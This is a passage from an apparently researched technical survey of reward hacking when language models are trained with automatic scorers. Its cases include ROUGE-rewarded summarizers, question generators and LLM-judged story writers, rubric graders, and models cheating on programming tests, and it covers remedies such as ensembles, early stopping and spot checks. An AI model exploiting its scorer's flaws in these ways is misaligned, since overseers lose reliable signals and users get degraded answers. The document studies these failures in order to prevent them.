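Using ROUGE as the reward raised ROUGE scores but made the summaries much harder to read. It also made them less relevant, even though ROUGE is meant to measure relevance. One summary of a Formula One report ended in fragments such as "Lewis Hamilton has. In 11 races. . The race." It scored 50.0 on ROUGE-1, while the summary from the model trained only on word prediction scored 41.6. ROUGE measures which words appear, not whether they form sentences, so a fragment can score as high as a sentence. When the researchers instead rewarded ROUGE-2, which counts two-word sequences, the summaries almost always ran to the maximum length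 and often stopped abruptly.

Combining the two kinds of training solved the readability problem. Like a KL penalty, word prediction keeps the model's output close to ordinary writing. However, the raters didn't check whether the summaries were true. In the Formula One example, the combined model mentioned "the 11 races in Bahrain", although the article describes only one race there.

*Multi-Reward Reinforced Summarization with Saliency and Entailment* (2018) kept the combined training for readability and added rewards for covering important phrases and for entailment. *Answers Unite! Unsupervised Metrics for Reinforced Summarization Models* (2019) points out that ROUGE's faults probably get worse when it is both the reward and the test. If the test has the same faults as the reward, it can't show that the model has exploited them.

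### Three rewards for writing questions

Xie, Pan and colleagues (2020), in *Exploring Question-Specific Rewards for Generating Deep Questions*, tested separate rewards for fluency, relevance and answerability. Their model read Wikipedia passages and wrote a question about them. For a passage $D$ and a question $Y$ of $T$ tokens, the rewards were

$$R_{\text{flu}} = -\exp\left(-\frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T}\ln P_{\text{LM}}(y_t \mid y_{<t})\right)$$

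$$R_{\text{rel}} = -\ln\left(1 - P_{\text{rel}}(D,Y) + \epsilon\right)$$

$$R_{\text{ans}} = -\ln\left(1 - \max_{i \le j}\sqrt{P_{\text{start}}(i)\,P_{\text{end}}(j)} + \epsilon\right)$$

The fluency reward is negative perplexity, so more predictable questions get a higher reward. The relevance reward uses a classifier's probability that the question fits the passage. The classifier learned to tell real questions from three kinds of flawed ones: questions about another passage, questions with a name not mentioned in the passage, and questions with the wrong name from the same passage.

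To score answerability, a question-answering model estimates where in the passage the answer starts ($i$) and ends ($j$), up to a maximum answer length. The reward is high if this model is confident about both positions, whether or not it is right. The small constant $\epsilon$ avoids taking the logarithm of zero.

The researchers trained one model with each reward and one with all three. BLEU, METEOR and ROUGE-L compare the questions with human-written ones, and the last three columns show how much each reward rose:

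| Reward used | BLEU-4 | METEOR | ROUGE-L | Fluency | Relevance | Answerability |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 13.46 | 21.39 | 35.06 | | | |
| Fluency | 15.22 | 19.49 | 35.08 | +1.48 | +0.49 | +0.03 |
| Relevance | 14.83 | 20.63 | 35.58 | +1.06 | +0.61 | +0.04 |
| Answerability | 13.95 | 18.73 | 34.07 | +1.30 | +0.18 | +0.21 |
| All three | 15.41 | 19.61 | 35.12 | +1.57 | +0.61 | +0.49 |

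Every reward rose in every run, and so did BLEU, partly because the original model's questions were too long and training shortened them. METEOR fell each time. People then rated questions about 200 passages without knowing which model had written them:

| Reward used | Fluency (1–5) | Relevance (1–3) | Answerable | Unreadable |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 3.98 | 2.77 | 67% | 11.8% |
| Fluency | 4.07 | 2.78 | 61% | 10.7% |
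| Relevance | 4.24 | 2.83 | 70% | 4.4% |
| Answerability | 3.82 | 2.63 | 46% | 11.0% |
| All three | 4.10 | 2.72 | 53% | 10.0% |

The answerability reward made far fewer questions answerable. Many questions in the training data ask for dates, and the question-answering model had apparently learned to assign high confidence to those. In response, the policy increased its share of "what year" questions from 11.2% to 45.0%. One high-scoring question from the model trained with all three rewards was "The Worst Journey in The Worst Journey was born in what year?"

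The fluency reward did little to improve fluency. It gave a high score to "Dan Smith was born in what year? Dan Smith" but a low score to a question about the film director Kenji Mizoguchi, which had the same fault but a rarer name. The relevance reward improved fluency more, probably because its classifier had learned to reject questions that made no sense.

Xie and colleagues conclude that a reward tends to improve the questions only if it tracks human judgment, which the relevance reward did best. Three rewards are little evidence for a general rule, and relevance ratings rose only slightly. The damage from the answerability reward is much clearer, and it persisted when the researchers added the other two rewards.

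A predictability reward doesn't always fail. In *Efficient Reinforcement Learning for Unsupervised Controlled Text Generation*, Upadhyay, Sudhakar and Maheswaran (2022) trained models to change the style of a sentence, for example from a negative review to a positive one. Their reward was a weighted sum of scores for style (weight 2), preserved content (1) and predictability (0.5). For their strongest starting model, human ratings of fluency on reviews rose from 3.87 to 4.64 out of 5. They didn't test the model without the predictability reward, so the improvement may have come more from the content reward, which encouraged the model to keep phrases that a person had written.

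### Relevance against completeness

In *Fine-Grained Human Feedback Gives Better Rewards for Language Model Training*, Wu, Hu and colleagues (2023) had people mark the errors in answers to ambiguous questions, each of which came with Wikipedia passages. Three reward models learned from these marks:

- The relevance model gives each part of a sentence +1, or −1 if it is irrelevant, repetitive or incoherent.
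- The factuality model gives each sentence +1, or −1 if the passages contradict it or don't support it. Since the passages are the standard, this measures faithfulness.
- The completeness model gives the whole answer one score, which is lower if information is missing.

The total reward for an answer is

$$R = 0.3\sum(\text{relevance}) + 0.5\sum(\text{faithfulness}) + 0.3\,(\text{completeness}) - \beta\,\text{KL}$$

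The researchers then removed one reward model at a time. The first two scores below are the shares of sentence parts and sentences that the reward models considered free of errors:

| Training | Relevance | Faithfulness | Completeness | ROUGE | Average length |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before reinforcement learning | 0.514 | 0.735 | 0.065 | 43.1 | 97 |
| All three rewards | 0.516 | 0.825 | 0.266 | 44.3 | 102 |
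| Without relevance | 0.249 | 0.771 | 0.742 | 38.5 | 179 |
| Without faithfulness | 0.716 | 0.640 | −0.177 | 43.2 | 78 |
| Without completeness | 0.565 | 0.799 | 0.123 | 43.6 | 94 |

Without the relevance reward, the model copied long stretches of the passages. Without the faithfulness reward, it answered directly, ignored the passages and often hallucinated. Removing the completeness reward had the mildest effect. The answers were concise and mostly faithful but left things out.

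Changing the weight on relevance, with the other two fixed, had a similar effect on a smaller scale:

| Weight on relevance | Relevance | Faithfulness | Completeness | Average length |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.4 | 0.637 | 0.760 | −0.231 | 75 |
| 0.3 | 0.513 | 0.816 | 0.139 | 99 |
| 0.2 | 0.425 | 0.860 | 0.241 | 110 |

A small change in the relevance weight can determine whether a model is rewarded for adding a background sentence that the passages support but the question doesn't call for. If the sentence has two parts, it earns 0.5 for faithfulness and loses twice the relevance weight. Before counting any gain in completeness, the total is −0.3 with a weight of 0.4, −0.1 with a weight of 0.3, and +0.1 with a weight of 0.2.

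Relevance and completeness conflict because a model can seldom predict exactly which facts the reader wants. Adding a fact makes the answer more complete if the reader wants it, but less relevant if it is padding. An ideal answer would score well on both, but without that information a model can raise one score only by risking the other. During training, relevance rose for about 250 steps and then fell, while completeness fell and then rose.

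The faithfulness score, like the completeness score, is higher for answers that include background copied from a passage, because copied text is unlikely to contain factual errors. More than 80% of the factual errors that people marked were in the part that directly answered the question. Giving relevance more weight removes the background and leaves the sentences that are more likely to be wrong.

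Most of these scores come from the reward models that trained the policy, which makes them weak evidence of quality. The relevance model was right about only 70% of sentence parts, and all 20 sampled mistakes concerned background information. Human comparisons on 200 questions are more independent. People found the answers more complete than those of a model trained on overall preferences in 39 cases and less complete in 19. On overall quality, the split was 61 to 49, which could easily be chance.

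### Hedging to match more keywords

Relevance rewards can still go wrong in current systems. Wen, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *CoRe*, describe a model that rewrites search queries on a large short-video platform. If somebody searches just after watching a video, the model uses that video to guess what they mean. Nobody can say what the correct rewrite is, so the reward comes from the platform's own relevance model:

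$$r = \frac{S_{\text{pos}}^{1.1}}{S_{\text{neg}}} \left(\frac{S_{\text{pos}}}{S_{\text{rand}}}\right)^{0.05}$$

Here $S_{\text{pos}}$ is the rewrite's average relevance to videos that users tended to click, $S_{\text{neg}}$ to videos they tended to ignore, and $S_{\text{rand}}$ to random ones.

In a pilot, the reward kept improving while the rewrites grew longer and more of them hit the limit of 30 tokens. The policy had learned to add clauses that covered several possible meanings. To give an invented example, it might turn "jaguar" into "jaguar top speed, or jaguar car prices, or jaguar habitat". The relevance model gave slightly higher scores to texts that shared more words with a video. Clicked videos tended to cover more of the possible meanings than ignored ones, so the extra clauses raised $S_{\text{pos}}$ and hardly changed $S_{\text{neg}}$. The relevance model also scored only the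 first 30 tokens, so running over the limit did not reduce the reward.

Wen and colleagues fixed this by multiplying the reward by a penalty for length and another for hitting the limit:

$$\min\left(\frac{25}{L},\,1\right)^{0.05} \times 0.98^{c}$$

$L$ is the length in tokens, and $c$ is 1 if the limit cut the rewrite off and 0 otherwise. A rewrite cut off at 30 tokens loses just under 3% of its reward. This small penalty reduced the share of rewrites that hit the limit from 82% to 38% when the researchers trained two models on the same week of data. The average relevance to clicked videos rose from 0.374 to 0.394, so rewrites could score well without the extra clauses.

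### Repetition and stray tokens in stories

An LLM judge can read for style, but a model rewarded by one can still learn to score higher without writing consistently better, as it can with keyword overlap or perplexity. In *Rubric Curriculum RL*, Motwani, Krishnan and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen3 4B to write short stories, using a judge that graded each one against a fixed list of criteria. The grades rose almost to the maximum, but the stories' win rate against the original model's did not consistently improve. A measure of repeated phrases rose from 11.5 to 13.6, and some stories contained stray non-English tokens. In one, a reporter had covered "small-town oddities for", followed by a stray token instead of a length of time.

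The judge may have failed to penalize such flaws in stories that it otherwise scored highly. GRPO-style training then reinforces the flaws along with the rest of the story.

A sensible criterion can also do harm if training continues for too long. The researchers trained models on one criterion at a time, such as plot coherence. Performance on the criterion kept improving for 200 steps, but overall quality peaked at around step 100 and then declined. Their own method therefore adds a new criterion every 100 steps and gives the newest one half the weight. The judge also compares stories with each other instead of grading them. These are the win rates against the original model on one fiction benchmark, with GPT-5.2 as the judge:

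| Criteria | Judge grades stories | Judge compares stories |
|---|---|---|
| All at once | 57.5% | 69.6% |
| Added gradually | 55.7% | 73.9% |

On this benchmark, comparing stories helped much more than adding the criteria gradually. With both changes, the repetition measure fell to 7.5, below the original model's, and people preferred the new stories in 70.5% of comparisons. Adding a KL penalty to the full method cut its win rate on the benchmark to 50.5%. A penalty strong enough to prevent reward hacking may also prevent the improvements the reward is meant to produce.

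### Rewards for staying in one language

A related problem is that reasoning models tend to drift into English even when the question is in another language, as *Language as a Latent Variable for Reasoning Optimization* (2026) reports. A common remedy, which DeepSeek used, is a language-consistency reward. In the paper's version, the reward is 1 if a language detector finds that the reasoning is in the prompt's language and 0 otherwise. This improved consistency in most languages but lowered accuracy, especially in languages with little training text. Starting the model's reasoning with a few words in the prompt's language worked better. It produced full consistency in ten languages, though not in Swahili, with only a small loss of accuracy.

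*GRPO Beyond English* (2026), a larger study, found a smaller average loss of accuracy. After training with a reward for reasoning in the language of the prompt, models trained on one language used it in 94.9% of their outputs. On average, they were only slightly less accurate than models rewarded for reasoning in English, although some combinations of model and language lost a lot of accuracy. The reward works only if the model sometimes uses the target language before training.

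*Logic-RL* (2025) found that mixing languages was associated with significantly worse reasoning on logic puzzles. This is compatible with the other results, because switching languages in the middle of an argument may be a sign of confusion, while reasoning entirely in English may suit a model that learned mostly from English. *Think Natively* (2025) tries to combine the benefits of English and the user's language by also rewarding the model when its reasoning in the user's language matches its English reasoning.

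Rewarding a model for reasoning in a particular language may not be enough to control the language of its answer. *Hidden Language Consistency Phenomena in Reasoning LLMs* (2026) found that several small reasoning models answered in the wrong language more often as tasks got harder. Letting them reason in any language didn't solve this. On the hardest tasks, a 7-billion-parameter DeepSeek model still answered in the requested language less than 90% of the time in six of the eight languages tested. A language detector also doesn't measure the quality of the text, so it gives the same reward to clumsy Swahili as to fluent Swahili.

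### Weighted sums, gates and minimums

Most of these rewards add up several scores. *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026) describes the weighted sum as the standard way to turn a checklist into a reward, and warns that an answer can make up for missing a critical criterion by meeting easier ones. The weights can set, for example, how much added completeness offsets a given loss of relevance, but they can't require both to be adequate.

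Suppose a model can give three answers to a question. The short one scores 1.0 for relevance and 0.2 for completeness, the long one scores 0.2 and 1.0, and the balanced one scores 0.55 for both:

| Rule | Short | Long | Balanced | Winner |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 70% relevance, 30% completeness | 0.76 | 0.44 | 0.55 | short |
| 50% each | 0.60 | 0.60 | 0.55 | short and long tie |
| 30% relevance, 70% completeness | 0.44 | 0.76 | 0.55 | long |
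| Product | 0.20 | 0.20 | 0.30 | balanced |
| Minimum | 0.20 | 0.20 | 0.55 | balanced |
| Gate: completeness if relevance is at least 0.5, otherwise 0 | 0.20 | 0 | 0.55 | balanced |

No choice of weights makes the balanced answer win, because it always gets 0.55 while either the short or the long answer gets at least 0.60. A developer who adjusted the weights in search of balance would see the model switch from short answers to long ones. Zhou, Liu and colleagues (2023) trained models on the data from Wu and colleagues with many different weights. In *Beyond One-Preference-Fits-All Alignment*, they acknowledge that people's preferences may not combine in this linear way.

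Gates and minimums also have drawbacks. If every answer in a group scores below 0.5 for relevance, the gate gives them all 0, and the model learns nothing from that prompt. Raising the long answer's relevance from 0.2 to 0.4 would still leave its reward at 0. Baichuan-M3's gate avoids this abrupt cutoff by opening gradually. The minimum does reward that improvement, but it doesn't reward progress on any other score, and a single mistaken low grade can determine the whole reward. *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* considers a compromise, which is to group criteria that must all hold, score each group as one item and add up the group scores.

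Even when a weighted sum is appropriate, the stated weights can misrepresent how much each score counts. If one score typically varies by 0.20 between answers and another by 0.05, the first has four times the influence at equal weights. *Topic-Guided Reinforcement Learning with LLMs for Enhancing Multi-Document Summarization* (2025) corrects for this by dividing each initial weight by the score's standard deviation. But the spreads can change during training. *Focal Reward* (2026) notes that models soon satisfy the easy criteria and lag on the hard ones, and it adjusts the weights as training proceeds.

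A developer can also leave the reward as a sum and apply the gate before release. On the video platform, a newly trained query rewriter replaces the old one only if all three reward measures improve and four other measures, including length and the share of rewrites that are cut off, stay within set limits. Over five months, this rule rejected 4 of 20 candidates, 3 of them because of the other four measures. Because the gate acts after training, it doesn't remove any of the signal the model learns from.

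## Can one tell before training how a reward score will be exploited?

People discovered most of the failures described so far only after training, by reading the outputs or asking others to rate them. Inspecting a scorer beforehand to predict what a model will learn from it would take fewer resources. Two studies from November 2026 suggest that such predictions are partly possible, but they require knowing which outputs the scorer overrates, and average accuracy doesn't show that.

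### Why average accuracy is a poor guide

Developers usually test a reward scorer on a fixed set of outputs, counting how often it ranks pairs of them as people do. Training then changes the outputs. Suppose a scorer overrates only 1% of a model's answers, all of them padded in the same way. Training leads the model to write more answers like these, and eventually the scorer may be wrong about most of what it grades.

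Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, measured this effect. Human labels were too expensive, so a large reward model stood in for people, and smaller reward models learned from its verdicts. When a policy trained on a smaller model's score, that score kept rising, but the large model's score rose at first and then fell. It followed the formula

$$R(d) = d\,(\alpha - \beta \ln d) \qquad d = \sqrt{\text{KL}(\text{policy} \,\|\, \text{starting model})}$$

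where $\alpha$ and $\beta$ are constants that depend on the reward model. The peak comes when $\ln d = \alpha/\beta - 1$, so a smaller $\beta$ lets training go further before it does harm. Gao and colleagues also show that ordinary random errors would slow the rise in the true score but never reverse it. The fall therefore needs another explanation, such as systematic errors on the kind of output that training reaches.

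Scorers with nearly equal accuracy can also rank new outputs differently. In *Helping or Herding?*, Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023) trained 25 reward models per task that differed only in their random seeds and had almost the same accuracy. But on two of the three tasks, two models that started from different seeds gave their highest scores to different outputs out of 16 more than half the time.

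Accuracy also ignores how far apart the scores are. Razin, Wang and colleagues prove in *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* (2025) that a scorer that ranks outputs perfectly can still train a policy very slowly if it gives nearly equal scores to the outputs that policy tends to produce. The same scorer may separate another policy's outputs well, so the best scorer depends on the policy. Their proof doesn't include GRPO's step of dividing by the spread of scores within each group, which would partly offset the slowdown. *RewardBench 2* (2025), a benchmark for reward models, accordingly treats accuracy as necessary but not sufficient for good training.

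### Selection error and its sign

A more useful measure is selection error, the probability that a scorer prefers the worse of two outputs that differ in quality, with a tie counting as half an error. Arunkumar, Gandhudi and colleagues (2026), in *Optimistic Verifiers Get Hacked*, combine it with the sign of the average error, which is positive if the scorer overrates outputs and negative if it underrates them. Here are two invented scorers:

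| Answer | True score | Scorer A | Scorer B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full and correct | 0.90 | 0.45 | 0.90 |
| Short and correct | 0.60 | 0.30 | 0.60 |
| Correct but padded | 0.40 | 0.20 | 1.00 |
| Wrong | 0.10 | 0.05 | 0.10 |
| Average error | | −0.25 | +0.15 |
| Selection error | | 0 of 6 pairs | 2 of 6 pairs |

Scorer B gives three of the four answers exactly the right score, but it scores the padded answer above both of the better ones, so training would reinforce padding most. Scorer A ranks all four answers correctly, even though every score is wrong. Halving all the scores would leave the advantages unchanged, since GRPO usually divides by the group's spread.

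Whether a score errs high or low matters because training pushes the model toward outputs that the score overrates. Underrating a good output wastes some of the training signal but doesn't reward any particular bad output. LLM judges can overrate heavily. In *Gaia2* (Froger, Andrews and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark for AI agents, only 53% of the attempts that an LLM judge passed deserved to pass. The published figures imply that the judge wrongly passed about 23% of all attempts and wrongly failed about 5%. When a checker combined exact tests with a judge, about 99% of the attempts it passed deserved to pass.

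### Training against scorers with known flaws

Arunkumar and colleagues chose a task where a computer can calculate the true score of every output, which is normally unknown. A list of access rules decides whether an AI agent may use a tool, based on ten features such as the user's role and the kind of data involved. These features can combine in only 124,416 ways, so a program can work out exactly which ones settled each decision. A language model then explains the decision in a few sentences. The explanation's true score combines precision (the share of cited features that mattered) with recall (how fully it covers a set of features that settles the decision), minus penalties for excessive length and for stating the wrong decision.

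The researchers built seven kinds of flawed scorer and audited them on prepared explanations, some faithful and others incomplete, padded or wrong. They then trained Qwen3 4B with each scorer for 150 steps, starting from a true score of 0.731. Where the last column has two figures, they come from two runs:

| Scorer | Selection error, first audit | Selection error, second audit | Average error | True score after training |
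|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exact | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.838, 0.905 |
| Checks only the stated decision | 0.504 | 0.453 | +0.163 | 0.714 |
| Checks whether the cited features settle the decision | 0.208 | 0.209 | +0.185 | 0.667, 0.639 |
| Recall only | 0.132 | 0.193 | +0.052 | 0.692 |
| Random errors on 5% of features | 0.043 | 0.080 | −0.027 | 0.821 |
| Random errors on 15% | 0.143 | 0.192 | −0.060 | 0.678, 0.648 |
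| Random errors on 30% | 0.308 | 0.351 | −0.117 | 0.641 |
| Can't tell some similar features apart | 0.030 | 0.036 | +0.020 | 0.844, 0.806 |
| Lacks one of the rules | 0.023–0.042 | 0.066 | −0.083 | 0.875, 0.840 |
| LLM judge | | 0.090 | −0.067 | 0.865 |

The second audit used the training rules and supplied the average errors. The researchers ran it after these training runs but before the replication, so it explains the results of these runs more than it predicts them.

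The third scorer shows the clearest reward hacking. In one run, the reward reached 0.940 on 96 held-out cases while the true score fell from 0.731 to 0.667. Training with the exact score instead raised the true score to an average of 0.871, about 0.20 higher than with the flawed reward. The model had learned to cite nearly every feature, because a list of all the features always determines the decision. One explanation cited eight features, five of them irrelevant. The explanations got slightly shorter, so a length limit would not have caught this.

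Rewarding recall alone had the same effect, but this time the model cited more features than before. The reward reached 0.974, while the true score fell to 0.692. The scorer that checked only the stated decision failed because almost every explanation got the decision right. In 137 of the 150 steps, the whole group therefore got the same reward and the model learned nothing.

The LLM judge did no measurable harm, although the researchers had expected it to. At the start of training, it gave the model's explanations an average score of 0.884, when the correct average was 0.731. It slightly underrated the prepared explanations, and it rarely preferred a worse explanation to a better one. Whether a judge appears to overrate or underrate can therefore depend on which texts an audit uses. This judge also had an easier task than most, since it only identified the cited features and a formula did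 the rest of the scoring. The result comes from a single run and is weak evidence about judges that grade a whole answer.

Arunkumar and colleagues fitted a simple rule to the results:

$$\text{damage} \approx \beta\, s\, u$$

Damage is the true score lost compared with exact training, $s$ is the selection error and $u$ is the share of steps in which rewards within the group differed. The constant $\beta$ was 1.81 for scorers that overrate and 0.77 for those that underrate, which makes overrating look 2.3 times as harmful, though much of that difference comes from dividing by $u$. The third scorer and the one with 15% random errors had similar selection errors and did about the same damage (0.20 and 0.23, compared with 0.19 and 0.22). Whether a scorer overrates or underrates seems to predict the kind of damage better than the amount.

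In a replication with different software and two models, the third scorer again did harm in all ten runs, although three of the results were within the margin of error. But the damage was only 0.02 to 0.10, and none of the explanations the researchers tested accounted for the difference. Both values of $\beta$ were also much lower. Recall alone did more damage than the third scorer (0.12 against 0.08 in matched runs), even though recall had the lower selection error. Selection error can therefore indicate that a scorer may do harm, but not how much.

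The task is also very different from grading a chatbot's answers. The models were small, and nobody can list every fact that belongs in a biography of Mary Anning. The closest parallel is between citing irrelevant features and adding irrelevant facts, which models also learned to do under factuality rewards. An audit of this kind would have given some warning, because factual precision overrates padded and one-claim answers, and these would have shown up as selection errors. A developer could write good, thin, padded, evasive and false answers to a few dozen questions, have people rank them, and count how often a scorer prefers the worse one.

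### Which flaws a model finds

An audit of the scorer alone treats every flaw as equally easy to find. But reinforcement learning can only reinforce what a model already produces, at least occasionally. Lyu, Zhao and Qin (2026), in *Which Loopholes Get Found?*, therefore predict that the first flaw a model exploits will be the one with the highest exposure:

$$\text{exposure} = N \times \text{share of answers with the flaw} \times \text{share of those the judge accepts}$$

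With $N$ answers per training step, a flaw's exposure is the expected number of undeserved rewards per step. If $N$ is 256, a flaw that appears in 4% of answers and that the judge misses 30% of the time has an exposure of 3.1. A flaw that appears in 0.3% of answers and that the judge misses 90% of the time has an exposure of 0.7, even though the judge misses it three times as often.

To test this, the researchers trained Qwen2.5 1.5B on mathematics problems, with an LLM judge comparing each answer with the correct one. They studied 14 known types of non-answer that some judges accept. The model wrote these only 19 times in 174,760 responses by itself, so the researchers first fine-tuned it on examples in which each type made up 0.3%, 1.2% or 4% of the answers. They rotated these shares among the types between runs to separate the effect of how often a type appeared from the effect of how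 readily the judge accepted it.

| Runs | Runs with exploitation | First flaw had the highest exposure | First flaw had the highest acceptance rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Four original judges | 7 | 7 | 3 |
| Three new judges | 5 | 5 | 3 |
| One flaw blocked by a rule | 4 | 3 | 0 |
| Only two flaws added | 6 | 6 | 2 |

The lowest exposure at which the original judges had been exploited was 1.92. In eight of the nine runs with new judges, this threshold correctly predicted whether exploitation would occur. A judge's accuracy did not help predict exploitation. One judge with an accuracy of 97.9% was exploited in all three runs on hard problems, while the less accurate model it was built from (93.3%) was exploited in one.

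Exploitation occurred only on hard problems. When most answers in a group fail, an undeserved pass gets an advantage about 2.6 times as large as on the easy problems. Blocking the first flaw a model exploited delayed exploitation by only 10 or 20 steps before the model found another. Exposure predicts only which flaw a model exploits first. In several runs, the model later switched to a flaw that the judge accepted more often.

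The method can't predict a flaw that nobody has listed, and the researchers had to plant the flaws they studied. Planting may be unnecessary for hallucination and relevance scores, because models already write padded and vague answers. If a score overrates such answers even slightly, that flaw could have high exposure from the start.

### A better grader with the same checklist

*Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues, May 2026) tested how much a stronger grader helps. The researchers trained Qwen2.5 7B to answer medical and science questions, each with its own checklist of criteria. Either GPT-4o-mini or the stronger GPT-OSS-120B decided which criteria an answer met. A panel of GPT-5.4, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6 graded the same answers, but its grades were not used in training.

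Every 25 steps, the researchers looked at the criteria for which the model had newly earned credit and counted those that all three panel members rejected:

| | GPT-4o-mini | GPT-OSS-120B |
|---|---|---|
| Criteria wrongly credited before training, medical | 10.3% of all criteria | 4.8% |
| Criteria wrongly credited before training, science | 19.8% | 5.5% |
| New credits that were wrong, medical | 39%, rising to 65% | 15–21%, no upward trend |
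| New credits that were wrong, science | 63%, rising to 75% | 19–28%, no upward trend |

Before the policy was trained, GPT-4o-mini wrongly credited about one medical criterion in ten. By the end of training, about two in three of the new credits were wrong. These rates have different denominators, but the contrast shows how training moves a policy toward answers that the grader wrongly credits. Larger policies, with 14 and 32 billion parameters, showed the same rise. The stronger grader made about a seventh as many of these mistakes, but they were of the same kinds, such as giving credit when an answer met only half of a two-part criterion or mentioned the right topic only in general terms.

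Using a stronger grader did not make up for what the checklists left out. When the panel compared medical answers, it preferred the trained model on 85.8% of the questions with the checklist, but preferred the original model on 78.4% without it. On a seven-point scale, completeness rose by 1.07, while factual correctness fell by 0.85, relevance by 1.10 and conciseness by 2.91. Items that reward an answer for including something made up 90.2% of the checklists' weight, so the model wrote longer answers with more claims, some of them false.

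These last verdicts depend partly on the instructions, which told the judges to prefer a short, accurate answer to a long list with several errors. The researchers also trained only one model per setting and had no people compare the final answers. The panel had agreed reasonably well with medical and scientific experts in a separate check, though it might share blind spots with the graders. Still, better grading alone evidently can't fix a reward that barely accounts for errors and padding.

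### Which remedies work?

Evaluating a policy with a different scorer from the one used in training can reveal reward hacking, though it doesn't prevent it. How much it reveals depends on how different the scorer is. Eisenstein and colleagues evaluated their policies with a larger reward model trained on the same data and with a separate language model, PaLM 2. The PaLM 2 evaluation revealed more reward hacking, probably because the larger reward model shared some errors with the smaller ones used in training.

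**Several scorers** help when their errors differ. Averaging five reward models started from different seeds raised the win rate of the chosen summaries from 85.3% to 90%. But when the reward came from entailment models, all five gave higher scores to short summaries with fewer numbers, and so did their average. *Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment* (2026) shows mathematically that averaging $n$ scorers shrinks independent errors in proportion to $1/\sqrt{n}$ but leaves a shared bias unchanged. In Rentschler and Roberts (2026), *Reinforcement Learning from Meta-Evaluation*, a policy trained on the average verdict of four models also learned to get favourable verdicts with empty assurances, and its accuracy in mathematics collapsed.

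A KL penalty mostly delays exploitation. Gao and colleagues found that it had the same effect on the true score as stopping training earlier, although they warn that this may depend on the settings. Mahmoud and colleagues used one in every run, and the model still exploited the weak grader. The penalty can matter more when a reward has a trivial maximum, as with Binary RAR, where a stronger penalty kept the model's answers from becoming very short.

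**Early stopping** keeps the best version of the model but doesn't fix the scorer's flaws. It needs a signal other than the reward, because with the weak grader the reward kept rising until the end of training or close to it. Mahmoud and colleagues propose a signal that needs no outside judge. They show the model being trained the checklist, let it write answers, and measure the probability it assigns to those answers without the checklist. When this measure stops improving, the model has probably stopped learning what the checklist requires. In their four main runs, the signal peaked within 100 steps of the peak in the panel's score. Stopping at the signal's peak instead of at the end raised the panel's score by less than 2%, but on HealthBench the model trained with the weak grader lost a quarter of its improvement by continuing.

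**Spot checks** have the best results, although the experiments used known answers or stronger automatic checks in place of people. *Verifier Errors in RLVR* (2026) found in simulations that checking a wider range of outputs left fewer hacks. Rentschler and Roberts gave the evaluating model the correct answer for 10% of the problems, and accuracy stayed stable; when they gave it for only 1%, accuracy fell slightly.

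Random checks can also fail. *Audit Where Hacks Pay* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026) started with a model that was already cheating on about a quarter of its programming answers, and checked a third of the answers that passed a weak test. When the answers were chosen at random, the model was cheating about half the time by the end. Cheating fell almost to zero when the researchers first checked the groups with the fewest passing answers, where an undeserved pass has the largest advantage.

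The penalty mattered as much as the selection. Suppose a pass earns 3.5 and a fail 0.5, and every pass in a group is undeserved. Lowering those passes to 0.5 makes all the rewards equal, so the model learns nothing from the group. Li and colleagues lowered them to −2.5 instead, as far below a fail as a pass is above it, which reverses the advantages. Rentschler and Roberts may have needed so few checks because their model hadn't yet learned to exploit the reward.

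Human checks would cost more. Meta's researchers cited an estimate of $4 per long answer. At that rate, checking 1% of 100,000 answers would cost $4,000. Human checks would also be less conclusive for relevance, because experts often disagree about it.
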